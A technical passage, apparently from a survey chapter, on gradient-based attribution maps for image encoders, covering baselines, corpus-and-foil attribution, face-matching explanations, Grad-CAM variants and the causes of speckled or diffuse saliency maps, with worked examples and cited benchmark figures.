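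GradientSHAP replaces the regular steps of integrated gradients with random ones. It is named after Shapley values, which divide a payoff among players according to what each adds on average to the possible coalitions (*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, 2026). According to the documentation of Captum, an attribution library for PyTorch, the program adds random noise to the image for each sample, picks a random baseline from a given set and picks a random point on the line between them. It multiplies the gradient at that point by the difference between image and baseline, then averages over the samples. The result approximates Shapley values only if the features are independent and the model is close to linear. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are not independent, so it is safer to treat GradientSHAP as a noisy form of integrated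 gradients.

Captum's default settings are five samples, no noise and a baseline of zeros. Five random points give a very rough estimate of an integral. Many image pipelines subtract the training set's average colour before encoding the image, so a baseline of zeros is a uniform image in that colour rather than black. *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2022) used 50 samples, a noise level of 0.2 and a blurred copy of the image as the baseline.

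### What the baseline adds

A plain gradient needs no baseline. Integrated gradients multiply by $x_p - x'_p$, so a pixel that has the same value in the image and the baseline gets a score of 0 whatever the encoder does with it. Suppose the pixels of the running example have the brightness values (0.1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.8) on a scale from 0 to 1, and the encoder's Jacobian is constant along the line. For the inner product, three plausible baselines give three quite different maps:

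| Baseline | Scores | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | (1.2, 3.5, 0.5, 0) | 5.2 |
| Average grey (0.475) | (−4.5, 0.175, 0.025, 0) | −4.3 |
| White (1) | (−10.8, −3.5, −0.5, 0) | −14.8 |

Pixel 1 is nearly black, so a black baseline gives it a smaller value than pixel 2, while the other two baselines give it a value much larger in magnitude. All three maps are correct, but each compares the image with a different baseline.

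Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and has a target value near zero. A black image meets both conditions for object classifiers, but such a baseline is harder to find for an encoder. If the representation has no negative components, the inner product of two representations is zero only when they share no active dimensions. A black image usually shares some with a photograph, so part of $\lVert h \rVert^2$ is not attributed to the pixels.

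For handwritten digits, Crabbé and van der Schaar used a black image as the baseline, which gives the black background a score of 0 in every map. This can make the maps of two encoders look more alike than the encoders are, and it may have raised the correlations of 0.31 to 0.44 reported earlier. For small colour photographs, they used a blurred copy of the image. The difference from this baseline is close to zero in smooth areas, which blurring hardly changes, and large along edges. A map may therefore trace an object's outline because of the blurring.

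Averaging over many baselines makes the map depend less on any one of them. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) introduces expected gradients, which draws the baselines from the training data. For the inner product, its scores add up to $\lVert h \rVert^2 - \langle h, \mu \rangle$, where $\mu$ is the average representation of the data, so the map explains how the image differs from a typical one. *FRInGe* (2026) reviews several such schemes and proposes a baseline at which a classifier's predictions carry the least information. This does not transfer directly to an encoder without a classifier, because it makes no predictions.

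### Length and angle

$J^\top h$ chooses its direction more sensibly than the signed mean, but it still reads only one. It measures how far each pixel moves the representation along $h$ and ignores the other $D - 1$ directions. For the four-pixel encoder, splitting each column of the Jacobian into a part along $h$ and a part at right angles to it gives:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
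|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score in $J^\top h$ | 12 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Movement along $h$ | 3.10 | 1.81 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Movement at right angles to $h$ | 7.38 | 0.86 | 1.98 | 0 |

To first order, movement along $h$ changes only the length of the representation, and movement at right angles to $h$ changes only its direction. Cosine similarity depends only on direction, so pixel 3 matters more than twice as much as pixel 2 for a retrieval system that uses it. But pixel 2 scores seven times as high as pixel 3 in $J^\top h$.

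The length of a representation carries information in some encoders. Draganov and colleagues trained SimCLR and the related method SimSiam on small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. The vectors were slightly shorter for new photographs of the same kind than for the training photographs, and much shorter for photographs from another dataset, CIFAR-100. Images with longer vectors were also easier to classify from their nearest neighbours, and human labellers agreed about them more often. The researchers conclude that length reflects the network's confidence, while direction, as is usually assumed, holds the information about the image. If so, $J^\top h$ shows which pixels make a photograph more familiar to the encoder, which is different from showing what the encoder represents. The training objective used the cosine similarity of these vectors, so the finding may be weaker for a representation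 taken from before the projection head.

Integrated gradients make the distinction less clear, because away from the image the inner product depends on both the length of $f(\tilde x)$ and its angle to $h$. Lin and colleagues compared the two targets using integrated gradients with a blurred baseline. In order of their scores, they either added pixels to a blurred image or removed them from the original, and measured the probability that a classifier on top of the encoder gave to the image's class. Adding important pixels should raise this probability quickly (high insertion score), and removing them should lower it quickly (low deletion score).

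| Encoder | Insertion, cosine | Insertion, inner product | Deletion, cosine | Deletion, inner product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, ImageNet photographs | 0.362 | 0.364 | 0.136 | 0.125 |
| SimSiam, CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.403 | 0.343 | 0.249 | 0.237 |
| ResNet-18, X-rays of bones and joints | 0.631 | 0.696 | 0.513 | 0.451 |

The inner product did better on the X-rays, where the encoder came from an ordinary classifier whose training never compared angles. For that encoder, adding pixels in random order already scored 0.624 on insertion, so the cosine map hardly helped. Results were mixed for the encoders trained on cosine similarity. With GradientSHAP, no difference between the two targets exceeded 0.025. These scores measure evidence for a class, so they can't show which target describes the representation better, but they give no general reason to prefer either one.

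Lin and colleagues also object to both targets because similarity to the image itself may mean little to a person. A pixel in a photograph of a dog can raise that similarity by distinguishing the photograph from those of other dogs, from those of cats, or from random noise, and the map does not show which.

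## Weighting each dimension by other images

Lin and colleagues avoid their own objection by measuring similarity to other images. For example, when a search for one cathedral returns another, the weights can come from the representation of the wrong cathedral. These weights have a clearer meaning than the equal weights of the signed mean.

### Similarity to one reference image

Encode a reference image once and call its representation $r$. The dot product of $r$ with the representation of a variable image $\tilde x$ is a weighted sum of components, so its gradient takes a single backward pass:

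$$g(\tilde x) = \sum_d r_d\, f_d(\tilde x), \qquad \nabla g(x) = J^\top r$$

This is label-free importance with $r$ in place of $h$. Suppose the four-pixel encoder gives the photograph $h = (3, 1, 2, 1)$, as before, and the reference $r = (1, 3, 0, 2)$. The map changes from (12, 7, 1, 0) to (−16, 6, 2, 0). Brightening pixel 1 weakens the match because it lowers dimensions 2 and 4, the strongest in the reference, so the pixel's score changes from the highest in the map to a negative value.

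As with any gradient, the negative score describes a slight brightening of the pixel and not its removal.

For cosine similarity $s$, we also have to differentiate the length of $h$:

$$\nabla s = \frac{1}{\lVert h \rVert\,\lVert r \rVert}\left(J^\top r - \frac{\langle h, r\rangle}{\lVert h \rVert^2}\, J^\top h\right)$$

The second term removes whatever a pixel contributes by making $h$ longer. In the example $\langle h, r\rangle = 8$ and $\lVert h \rVert^2 = 15$, so the formula subtracts 8/15 of the label-free map:

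| Target | Map |
|---|---|
| Inner product with $h$ (label-free) | (12, 7, 1, 0) |
| Dot product with $r$ | (−16, 6, 2, 0) |
| Cosine similarity to $r$ | (−1.55, 0.16, 0.10, 0) |

Pixel 2 scores three times as high as pixel 3 under the dot product but only about one and a half times as high under cosine similarity, because much of pixel 2's effect is to lengthen $h$.

The cosine map is harder to interpret for close matches. When $r$ points almost the same way as $h$, the two terms nearly cancel and the remainder reflects the small difference between the images, so the map shows which pixels could make them even more alike. Integrated gradients from a blurred or black baseline are a better choice for explaining why the top search result matched, because that question is about what the images already have in common. The dot product doesn't have this problem, but for a close match its map is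 nearly the same as the label-free one, apart from scale.

The signed maps in *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) show which regions bring an image closer to a reference and which push it away. When a bee is compared with a fly, the wings bring the images closer and the stripes push them apart. A car differs from a bicycle over most of its body, but not strongly at the wheels.

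### A corpus and a foil

A single reference image also contributes its background, its lighting and anything else that happens to be in it. Lin and colleagues therefore use a set of images, the corpus, and contrast it with a second set, the foil. Their method is contrastive corpus attribution, or COCOA. Its explanation target is the average cosine similarity to the corpus $C$ minus the average cosine similarity to the foil $F$:

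$$\gamma(\tilde x) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} s(\tilde x, c) - \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{v \in F} s(\tilde x, v)$$

With dogs as the corpus and cats as the foil, the map shows what makes a photograph look more like a dog than like a cat. The target equals the dot product of the photograph's representation, scaled to unit length, and a fixed vector, which is the average unit-length representation of the corpus minus that of the foil. After encoding both sets once, a program can compute a plain gradient map in one backward pass, however many images the sets contain.

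For example, let the corpus be the single reference $r = (1, 3, 0, 2)$ and the foil a single image with the representation (0, 3, 1, 2), and use dot products to keep the numbers simple. The separate maps for the corpus and the foil are (−16, 6, 2, 0) and (−16, 6, 0, 0), so their difference is (0, 0, 2, 0). Pixels 1 and 2 cancel because they have the same effect on both similarities. This leaves only pixel 3, which has a positive effect on similarity to the corpus and none on similarity to the foil.

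The subtraction also helps with the zero-point problem of label-free importance. Adding the same vector to every representation doesn't change the difference between two averages, so the map stays the same with dot products. With cosine similarity, the subtraction solves only part of the problem, because adding the vector also changes the representations' lengths and the angles between them.

In their main experiments, Lin and colleagues used 100 training images of one class as the corpus and 1,500 random training images as the foil. By their calculation, 1,500 images are enough to estimate an image's average similarity to the foil to within 0.05 with at least 99% probability. The corpus can be much smaller. A single image could work well, and using more than 20 barely changed the results.

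### Insertion and deletion scores

The insertion and deletion scores that Lin and colleagues used to compare the targets have an exact definition. Rank the pixels of an image $x$ from the highest to the lowest score in the map, and let the mask $m_\alpha$ select the top share $\alpha$ of them. Let $x^b$ be a blurred copy of the image and $\eta$ some measure of the model's output. Then

$$\text{Insertion} = \int_0^1 \eta\big(m_\alpha x + (1 - m_\alpha)\, x^b\big)\, d\alpha, \qquad \text{Deletion} = \int_0^1 \eta\big((1 - m_\alpha)\, x + m_\alpha x^b\big)\, d\alpha$$

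Each score is the average of $\eta$ as $\alpha$ grows from 0 to 1, and a good map has high insertion and low deletion. Here $\eta$ is the probability that a classifier gives to the corpus's class, and the photographs belong to that class themselves. With integrated gradients and cosine similarity, the results were as follows (insertion / deletion):

| Target | SimCLR, ImageNet | SimSiam, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, X-rays |
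|---|---|---|---|
| Image itself (label-free) | 0.362 / 0.136 | 0.403 / 0.249 | 0.631 / 0.513 |
| Image itself minus foil | 0.377 / 0.125 | 0.401 / 0.243 | 0.690 / 0.453 |
| Corpus | 0.377 / 0.147 | 0.355 / 0.249 | 0.653 / 0.500 |
| Corpus minus foil (COCOA) | 0.422 / 0.119 | 0.386 / 0.230 | 0.807 / 0.330 |
| Random order | 0.269 / 0.268 | 0.329 / 0.329 | 0.624 / 0.629 |

On ImageNet, using either the corpus or the foil alone raises the insertion score by 0.015, while using both raises it by 0.060. The corpus alone helps little, presumably because much of what makes a photograph resemble church photographs also makes it resemble photographs in general.

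COCOA had the best deletion score for all three encoders, but on CIFAR-10 its insertion score was lower than the label-free target's. When Lin and colleagues replaced cosine similarity with the dot product in all the targets, COCOA had the higher insertion score, 0.379 against 0.343.

The comparison favours COCOA because the scores measure evidence for the corpus's class. COCOA is given 100 examples of that class, while the label-free target uses no information about which class will be tested. The scores therefore show only that COCOA is good at finding evidence for the class in its corpus.

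This is clearer when the image being explained is from a different class than the corpus. For a normal X-ray and a corpus of abnormal ones, for example, the map should show which parts of the X-ray make its representation more like those of the corpus. On the X-rays, COCOA had an insertion score of 0.647, against 0.406 for a random order and 0.394 for the label-free target. The label-free map can't show this because it doesn't depend on the corpus.

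The corpus can also be text, because CLIP represents captions and photographs in the same space. For example, the caption "This is a photo of a bicycle" can supply the direction. Lin and colleagues tried this with RISE, which covers random parts of the image instead of taking gradients. In a picture of a bicycle and a car, the map highlighted whichever of the two the caption named. They warn that COCOA can't explain similarity to a corpus if the encoder has learned nothing about that corpus.

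### Face matching

Face matching software accepts two photographs as showing the same person if the cosine similarity of their representations exceeds a threshold $t$. A traveller rejected at a border gate may want to know which parts of the face caused the rejection.

*Efficient Explainable Face Verification based on Similarity Score Argument Backpropagation* (Huber, Luu and colleagues, 2023) uses the match threshold $t$ in its method, xSSAB. The cosine similarity of two unit-length representations $a$ and $b$ is the sum of the products $a_d b_d$. If all $D$ dimensions contributed equally to a pair that only just passed the threshold, each product would be $t/D$. xSSAB treats a dimension as an argument for the match if its product is at least $t/D$, and as an argument against it otherwise. It then differentiates the sum for each group separately, takes absolute values, averages over the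 colour channels and subtracts the "against" map from the "for" map. A slight blur makes the result less fragmented.

In the example, the products are 0.21, 0.21, 0 and 0.14, which add up to 0.55. With a threshold of 0.4, dimensions 1, 2 and 4 count as evidence for the match. Dimension 3 counts as evidence against it, but its gradient has a weight of 0 because the reference is 0 there. The "for" group therefore makes up the whole cosine similarity, and its map without signs is (1.55, 0.16, 0.10, 0). Pixel 1 looks like the best evidence for the match, although brightening it lowers the similarity. This happens because xSSAB sorts the dimensions into for and against, then labels each pixel by the dimensions it influences most.

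Huber and colleagues tested xSSAB on errors with a known cause. They pasted small patches of a stranger's face into one photograph of a matching pair, which often made the software reject the pair. For pairs of different people they did the reverse, which often made the software accept them. They then restored the original pixels in the order given by each map and measured how quickly the errors disappeared. For wrongly accepted pairs on one of four networks, the area under the error curve was 2.57 for xSSAB and 4.06 for a random order. xFace, which hides parts of the face and measures how the score changes, did better, with areas between 1.63 and 1.76, but it took over 12 seconds per map, while xSSAB took 0.24.

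Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi (2024), in *Explainable Face Verification via Feature-Guided Gradient Backpropagation*, argue that gradients of the final score fluctuate so much that an important dimension can vanish from the map (the next section deals with this noise). Their method for the first face works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient $G_d$ of each component $a_d$ with respect to the pixels, which takes $D$ backward passes.
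2. Take absolute values and divide each map by its norm, $\tilde G_d = |G_d| / \lVert G_d \rVert$, so that no dimension dominates because its gradients happen to be large.
3. Give each dimension the weight $w_d = a_d b_d / (\lVert a \rVert \lVert b \rVert)$. These weights add up to the cosine similarity.
4. Subtract an equal share of the threshold from each weight and add up the maps:

$$S = \sum_{d=1}^{D} \tilde G_d \left(w_d - \frac{t}{D}\right)$$

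5. Put the positive values of $S$ in a similarity map, which explains acceptances, and the negative values in a dissimilarity map, which explains rejections.

In the four-pixel example, taking absolute values turns every row of the Jacobian into (4, 1, 1, 0), and dividing by the norm gives (0.94, 0.24, 0.24, 0). The weights minus the threshold shares add up to $s - t$, so the map is always $(s - t)$ times (0.94, 0.24, 0.24, 0). All three influential pixels therefore appear in the similarity map when the threshold is 0.4 and in the dissimilarity map when it is 0.6. No choice of threshold or reference can show that pixel 1 opposes the match while pixel 2 supports it.

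The rows of a real Jacobian have different shapes, so some regions can be positive and others negative. But as in xSSAB, the sign depends on whether the dimensions that respond to a region have similar values in the two faces, not on whether the region raises or lowers those values. Dividing by the norm also has the drawback of giving a dimension that barely responds to the photograph as much weight as one that responds strongly.

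Lu and colleagues measured insertion and deletion with the accuracy of face matching over a whole dataset in place of a class probability. The table gives their results in per cent on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard collection of face photographs. CorrRISE is a method of random masking:

| Method | Similarity: deletion | Similarity: insertion | Dissimilarity: deletion | Dissimilarity: insertion |
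|---|---|---|---|---|
| xSSAB | 25.98 | 84.49 | 49.72 | 93.44 |
| Feature-guided | 24.18 | 86.28 | 44.03 | 93.35 |
| CorrRISE | 24.51 | 86.80 | 81.36 | 89.81 |

The feature-guided maps beat xSSAB on deletion, and the gain was larger for dissimilarity maps. Results were the same on two other face datasets. We cannot tell from these results which step helped, because the two methods differ in the normalisation, the weights and the point at which they drop the signs.

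Before computing the scores, Lu and colleagues blurred every map with the same Gaussian filter, because gradient maps consist of sparse points and tend to get unbalanced insertion and deletion scores. The blur makes the comparison with masking methods fairer. But the scores then apply to blurred regions, so they are not evidence for the fine detail in the original maps.

### Grad-CAM for encoders

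Grad-CAM usually weights the channels of the last convolutional layer by the average gradients of a class score, adds up the weighted activations and sets negative totals to zero. A model without class scores needs another target for the gradients.

In *Adapting Grad-CAM for Embedding Networks*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020) get their weights from the triplet loss, a training objective that compares an anchor image with one image of the same class and one of a different class. The loss is positive unless the anchor is closer to the image of its own class than to the other image by a set margin. A single triplet gives unreliable weights, so they average the weights over 50 triplets and keep only the 50 channels, out of 2,048, with the highest weights. A new photograph has no label, so it has no triplets, and they use the weights of the training image with the nearest representation instead.

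They measured the share of each map that fell inside a box around the bird in a photograph. A uniform map scored 0.543, a single triplet 0.615, and 50 triplets 0.643. Keeping only the top channels raised the score to 0.760, so pooling over triplets contributed the smaller part of the gain. The target is a problem, though, because a good match has a low loss. The formula therefore gives the highest weights to channels that make the match worse when they become more active.

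A simpler target does about as well. *Generalizing GradCAM for Embedding Networks* (Bachhawat, 2024) takes the dot product with the average representation of the bird's species, which is a corpus without a foil. With all channels, this scored 0.789, while using the photograph's own representation scored 0.776. Both scores come from a new network, on which a uniform map scored 0.522. The near tie suggests that the test doesn't distinguish the two questions, because either map scores well as long as it highlights the bird.

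The choice between dot product and cosine similarity matters more for Grad-CAM. *GAM* (Barkan, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) drew boxes from the maps of image pairs with the same label and measured their overlap with the true boxes. With a ResNet, Grad-CAM scored 57.3% for the dot product and 39.1% for cosine similarity. In such networks, the representation has no negative components, so the dot product gives every channel a weight of zero or more. Cosine similarity subtracts a multiple of $h$, which makes some weights negative, and Grad-CAM then sets whole regions to zero.

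The paper's own method, GAM, removes negative gradients before combining the channels and scores 57.1% for cosine similarity. GAM finds the object more reliably, but the negative weights were a correct part of the cosine gradient, and without them the map no longer shows what lowers the similarity.

### Which part matches which part

All the maps so far show which parts of one image make it similar to another, but not which parts of the other image they match. Two street scenes might match because both contain a red bus, or because the bus in the first resembles a red shopfront in the second. The map of the first scene would highlight the bus in both cases.

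Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*, score pairs of features instead. For inputs $x$ and $y$ with baselines $x'$ and $y'$, the score of feature $i$ in one and feature $j$ in the other is

$$A_{ij} = (x_i - x'_i)\left(\sum_{d} \bar J^{x}_{di}\, \bar J^{y}_{dj}\right)(y_j - y'_j)$$

Here $\bar J^{x}$ and $\bar J^{y}$ are integrated Jacobians, the averages of each encoder's Jacobian along the straight line from baseline to input. A pair gets a large positive score if both features push the representations in similar directions. The scores add up to the dot product of the two representations if the baselines have almost no similarity to anything. As with integrated gradients, such baselines are hard to find for an encoder without negative outputs.

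If both images have the Jacobian of the four-pixel example, the sum in brackets is 64 for the pair of first pixels, 4 for the pair of second pixels, 4 for the pair of third pixels and 0 for every other pair. The values for matching pixels are the squared gradient norms. Summing the table of pairs $A_{ij}$ over all $j$ gives the ordinary integrated-gradients map of $x$ for the dot product with $r - r'$, where $r'$ is the representation of the baseline $y'$.

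A table for every pair of pixels would be far too large, so Moeller and colleagues work with image patches. A user can select a box in one photograph and see which patches of another match it. The method needs full Jacobians at every step along the line, so it takes many more backward passes than a single similarity map does.

*Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) applies integrated Jacobians to CLIP and describes integrated gradients as not applicable to encoders that compare two inputs. That claim is too strong, because integrated gradients give a valid map of one input when the other is held fixed, although they don't show which features of the two inputs are paired.

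*Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) estimates interactions without gradients. Its method hides random parts of an image and its caption, then fits a model with one term for each part and one for each pair of parts. An image of 196 patches and a caption of 30 tokens have 25,425 pairs, so for larger inputs the method estimates only the most promising ones. In the paper's tests on two standard image collections, methods that score pairs did better than ordinary saliency maps, as measured by the paper's own extensions of insertion and deletion to pairs.

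Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors*, explain similarity using concepts instead of pixels. They train a sparse autoencoder on an encoder's representations, remove one of the autoencoder's features at a time from each image's representation, and record how much the similarity changes. For a striped shirt and a striped blouse, the most important concept was stripes, followed by the neckline. A saliency map could highlight the fabric but couldn't show whether its colour or its pattern mattered.

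They also tested how well a linear regression could predict the similarity of two images from an explanation of that similarity. On average across six encoders, including DINOv3, the concept scores explained 94% of the variance in cosine similarity, while a plain gradient map, made by adding the gradients of both images, explained 74%. But the test favors concept scores. Roberts and colleagues prove that if the concepts reconstruct the representations exactly, their scores for a dot product add up to twice that dot product, which leaves little for a linear regression to fit. Plain gradients don't have this property, and a gradient map can correctly describe small changes without showing how similar two images are.

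## Why maps come out erratic or diffuse

Wickstrøm and colleagues show two of their averaged gradient maps next to maps from their masking method. For a photograph of a dog, both methods give the dog high scores, but the researchers call the gradient map "much more erratic and unfocused". For a photograph of two objects, the masking map covers both, while the gradient map is brightest in the gap between them.

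Being erratic and being diffuse are separate faults with different causes, and fixing one can cause the other. A map is erratic if its high scores are scattered in speckles, so that neighbouring pixels get very different scores. It is diffuse if it gives substantial scores to most of the image, so that the object barely stands out, however smooth the map is. The map with the bright gap has a third fault, highlighting the wrong place, which even a smooth and concentrated map can have.

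The masking method has an advantage in these comparisons. Its map is a weighted average of 3,000 masks, each a 7 × 7 grid smoothly enlarged to 224 × 224 pixels. Each mask changes gradually over about 32 pixels, so the map can't contain speckles, whatever the encoder does. Gradient maps can be speckled because they score each pixel separately.

### Noise in ordinary class maps

Class saliency maps are speckled too, so part of the speckle does not come from using representations. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) looked for the cause by gradually changing a photograph, too slightly for a person to notice, and plotting the derivatives of the class score with respect to one pixel's three colour values along the way. The classifier recognised the object at every step, but the derivatives changed a lot relative to the largest derivative in the map.

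A ReLU network is linear within small regions of pixel space, and its gradient jumps whenever a change to the image switches a unit on or off. Training rewards correct outputs but does not directly make the gradient vary smoothly. Smilkov and colleagues therefore suspect that much of the speckle in saliency maps is meaningless local variation, though they leave open the possibility that the scattered pixels are central to the network's decision.

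In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied how quickly gradients stop resembling each other as the input changes. They built networks with random weights and 200 ReLUs per hidden layer, each taking one number as input and producing one as output, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed gradually, like a random walk, but with 24 it looked like white noise, where the value at one point gives no information about the value at the next.

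One explanation for why a deep ReLU network's gradients vary so much between inputs comes from counting paths. The gradient is a sum over all the paths from input to output on which every unit is active. For two typical inputs, about half of the units that are active for one are also active for the other. Through $L$ layers, the share of common paths is therefore about $1/2^L$, and so is the correlation between the two gradients. With ten layers, the correlation is about 0.001.

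In residual networks such as ResNet-50, which have connections that bypass layers, the correlation falls only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{L}$ when batch normalisation is used. The proofs concern the gradient of the sum of all the network's outputs. For an encoder, this sum is $D$ times the average component $\bar h$, so the proofs apply directly to the signed mean. However, they assume random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the effect. The proofs also concern gradients at different inputs, not at neighbouring pixels of one image, so they make speckle plausible but do not prove its cause.

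Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*. They trained classifiers that differed only in how much the sharp corner of their ReLUs was rounded off, and measured the graininess of the gradient maps by how much fine spatial detail they contained. On three datasets of small images, one of them at two sizes, the maps became grainier on average as the corner got sharper.

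At least some of the speckle in a saliency map correctly reflects how abruptly the network reacts to tiny changes in its input. Removing the speckle makes the map easier to read, but the map then describes a smoother network than the one in use.

### What combining 2,048 gradients adds

A simplified model separates this noise from the effect of the aggregation rule. Suppose the image is greyscale and the derivatives of the 2,048 dimensions are drawn independently, across both dimensions and pixels, from normal distributions with mean zero. Their standard deviation is $\sigma$ on the background and $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$ on the object, so a small change to an object pixel typically moves the representation about 1.4 times as far as the same change to a background pixel.

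For a pixel with standard deviation $s$, the signed mean is again normally distributed around zero, with standard deviation $s/\sqrt{D}$. Its size, with the sign dropped, averages $0.80\,s/\sqrt{D}$ and has a standard deviation of $0.60\,s/\sqrt{D}$. The scores within one region therefore vary by 0.60/0.80, or about 76% of their average. The number of dimensions cancels out of this ratio, because extra dimensions shrink the average and the variation equally. The probability that a random background pixel outranks a random object pixel is

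$$1 - \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\sqrt{2} \approx 0.39$$

If the signed mean carried no information about the object, this would be 0.5.

The mean absolute value behaves quite differently. It averages 2,048 positive numbers, so chance differences between pixels nearly disappear:

| Rule | Variation within a region | Background level, relative to the object | Background outranks object |
|---|---|---|---|
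| Size of the signed mean | 76% | 71% | 39% |
| Mean absolute value | 1.7% | 71% | almost never |
| Gradient norm | 1.6% | 71% | almost never |
| Variance | 3.1% | 50% | almost never |

The signed mean gives an erratic map, and the mean absolute value gives a diffuse one. Under the mean absolute value, the background gets 71% of the object's score because its derivatives are $1/\sqrt{2}$ times as large as the object's. The variance squares this ratio to 50%, which improves the contrast but adds no information.

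The signed mean is just as diffuse on average, but speckle makes this hard to see. Averaging the absolute values of its scores over blocks of 10 × 10 pixels cuts the variation from 76% to about 8%, and a background block then scores higher than an object block in less than one in a thousand comparisons. So in this model, blurring turns an erratic map into a diffuse one that shows where the object is. The program must take absolute values before it blurs, because positive and negative scores of neighbouring pixels would cancel.

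The factor $\sqrt{2}$ is an assumption, and real class maps have more contrast. In the benchmark of 13 attribution methods by Nishankar and colleagues, objects filled 18% of the image on average. Plain class saliency gave them 44% of the total score on ResNet-50 and 30% on the vision transformer ViT-B/16. If every object filled 18% of the image, its pixels would score about 3.6 times as high as the background on ResNet-50 and about twice as high on ViT-B/16. If the model uses these ratios instead of $\sqrt{2}$, the signed mean still ranks a background pixel above an object pixel in 17% of comparisons for ResNet-50 and 30% for ViT-B/16.

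### Correlated dimensions and shared signs

The dimensions of a real encoder are not independent. If the derivatives of any two dimensions have a correlation of 0.1 at every pixel, the signed mean becomes about 14 times larger because the derivatives cancel less, but it still varies around zero and the figures of 76% and 39% stay the same. The mean absolute value gets noisier because it no longer averages 2,048 independent values. Its variation within a region rises from 1.7% to about 7%, or to about 36% at a correlation of 0.5. An encoder with strongly correlated dimensions can therefore produce a speckled map under any of the four rules.

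A shared sign has a much larger effect on the signed mean. If 54% of the derivatives on the object are positive and the background is unchanged, the object scores about eight times as high as the background, and the variation among its pixels drops to 22%. The map would then highlight the object clearly, but it would highlight the gap between two objects just as clearly if the same small majority of positive derivatives occurred only there. The mean absolute value would hardly change in either case.

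That could explain the second example of Wickstrøm and colleagues. Alternatively, the encoder may be more sensitive in the gap, for instance because the background there is smooth. Mapping the gradient norm for the same photograph would help to distinguish these explanations, since the norm does not depend on whether the gradients share a sign and would stay high in the gap only if the encoder were more sensitive there.

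The combined map can also be diffuse when each dimension's own map is concentrated. If each dimension responds to a different tenth of the photograph, the absolute values of their gradients add up to an even layer over the whole photograph. This map is correct, because the representation as a whole depends on the whole photograph. The only way to get a narrower map is to compute it for part of the representation, for example with a reference image.

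### Colours, clipping and rescaling

Before anyone sees a map, a program turns its scores into colours, usually by stretching them to run from 0 to 1. This step can create or hide either fault. The table applies it to the noise model, for an image of 224 by 224 pixels with an object that fills a quarter of it:

| Map | Treatment | Background average | Object average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed mean, signs kept | Stretch from lowest to highest | 50% | 50% |
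| Size of the signed mean | Stretch from lowest to highest | 14% | 20% |
| Size of the signed mean | Cap at the 99th percentile, then stretch | 26% | 37% |
| Mean absolute value | Stretch from lowest to highest | 12% | 84% |
| Mean absolute value, one pixel with score 0 | Stretch from lowest to highest | 66% | 94% |

If a map keeps the signs of the gradients, a pixel with no influence falls in the middle of the colour scale, and the object differs from the background only by looking rougher. Wickstrøm and colleagues use red for high scores and blue for low scores in their figures. If they kept the signs, some of the dog map's unfocused look comes from the colours.

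Dropping the signs makes most of the map dark, because a few extreme pixels set the top of the scale. Smilkov and colleagues had the same problem with class maps, some of which were almost entirely black, and they recommend capping the scores at the 99th percentile. In the model, this makes typical pixels nearly twice as bright. It also makes the map look less sparse, although the background still has about 71% of the object's level.

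The last two rows show the opposite distortion. Stretching the mean absolute value subtracts the lowest score from every pixel, which removes most of the even layer and makes a diffuse map look sharp. If a single pixel scores 0, perhaps in a corner that doesn't affect the encoder's output, the subtraction changes nothing and the layer stays. Nearly identical maps from two photographs can therefore look very different after stretching. Dividing by the highest score without subtracting the lowest avoids this.

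Some methods multiply the map by the input image, which also tends to make it look sharper. Smilkov and colleagues point out that an edge in the image then appears in the product even if the map has no edge there. If black has the value 0, black pixels also always score 0, as they do in integrated gradients with a black baseline.

Whether to drop the gradient's signs depends on the images. Smilkov and colleagues find the sign of a class gradient informative for handwritten digits, which are always white on black. For photographs, they get clearer maps without it, perhaps because a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one give gradients of opposite sign.

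### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad, the method of Smilkov and colleagues, reduces speckle by averaging the maps of many noisy copies of the image. For a class map $M$ it computes

$$\hat M(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M(x + \varepsilon_i)$$

where each $\varepsilon_i$ is random noise with standard deviation $\tau$. They suggest setting $\tau$ to 10–20% of the range between the image's lowest and highest values, and saw little further change beyond 50 copies. They chose these settings by looking at maps, and found that the best noise level depends on the image.

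The noise level also affects which properties of the network the map describes. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, treat the class score as a sum of waves over the pixel values. Differentiating a wave multiplies it by its frequency, so a plain gradient exaggerates the fastest ripples. Adding noise damps them. If the program squares the gradients before averaging over the copies, a ripple of frequency $\omega$ contributes to the map with a weight proportional to

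$$\omega^2 e^{-8\pi^2\tau^2\omega^2}$$

This weight peaks at $\omega = 1/(2\sqrt{2}\,\pi\tau)$, so doubling the noise halves the frequency the map mostly reflects. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that two noise levels can give contradictory scores for the same network and image. Someone who tunes the noise until the map looks right is therefore choosing among these scores by personal preference.

SmoothGrad's noise also pushes some pixels outside the range of valid colour values, where the network has had no training. *AdaptGrad* (2024) reports that this affects up to 12.62% of pixels and argues that SmoothGrad thereby adds a second source of speckle.

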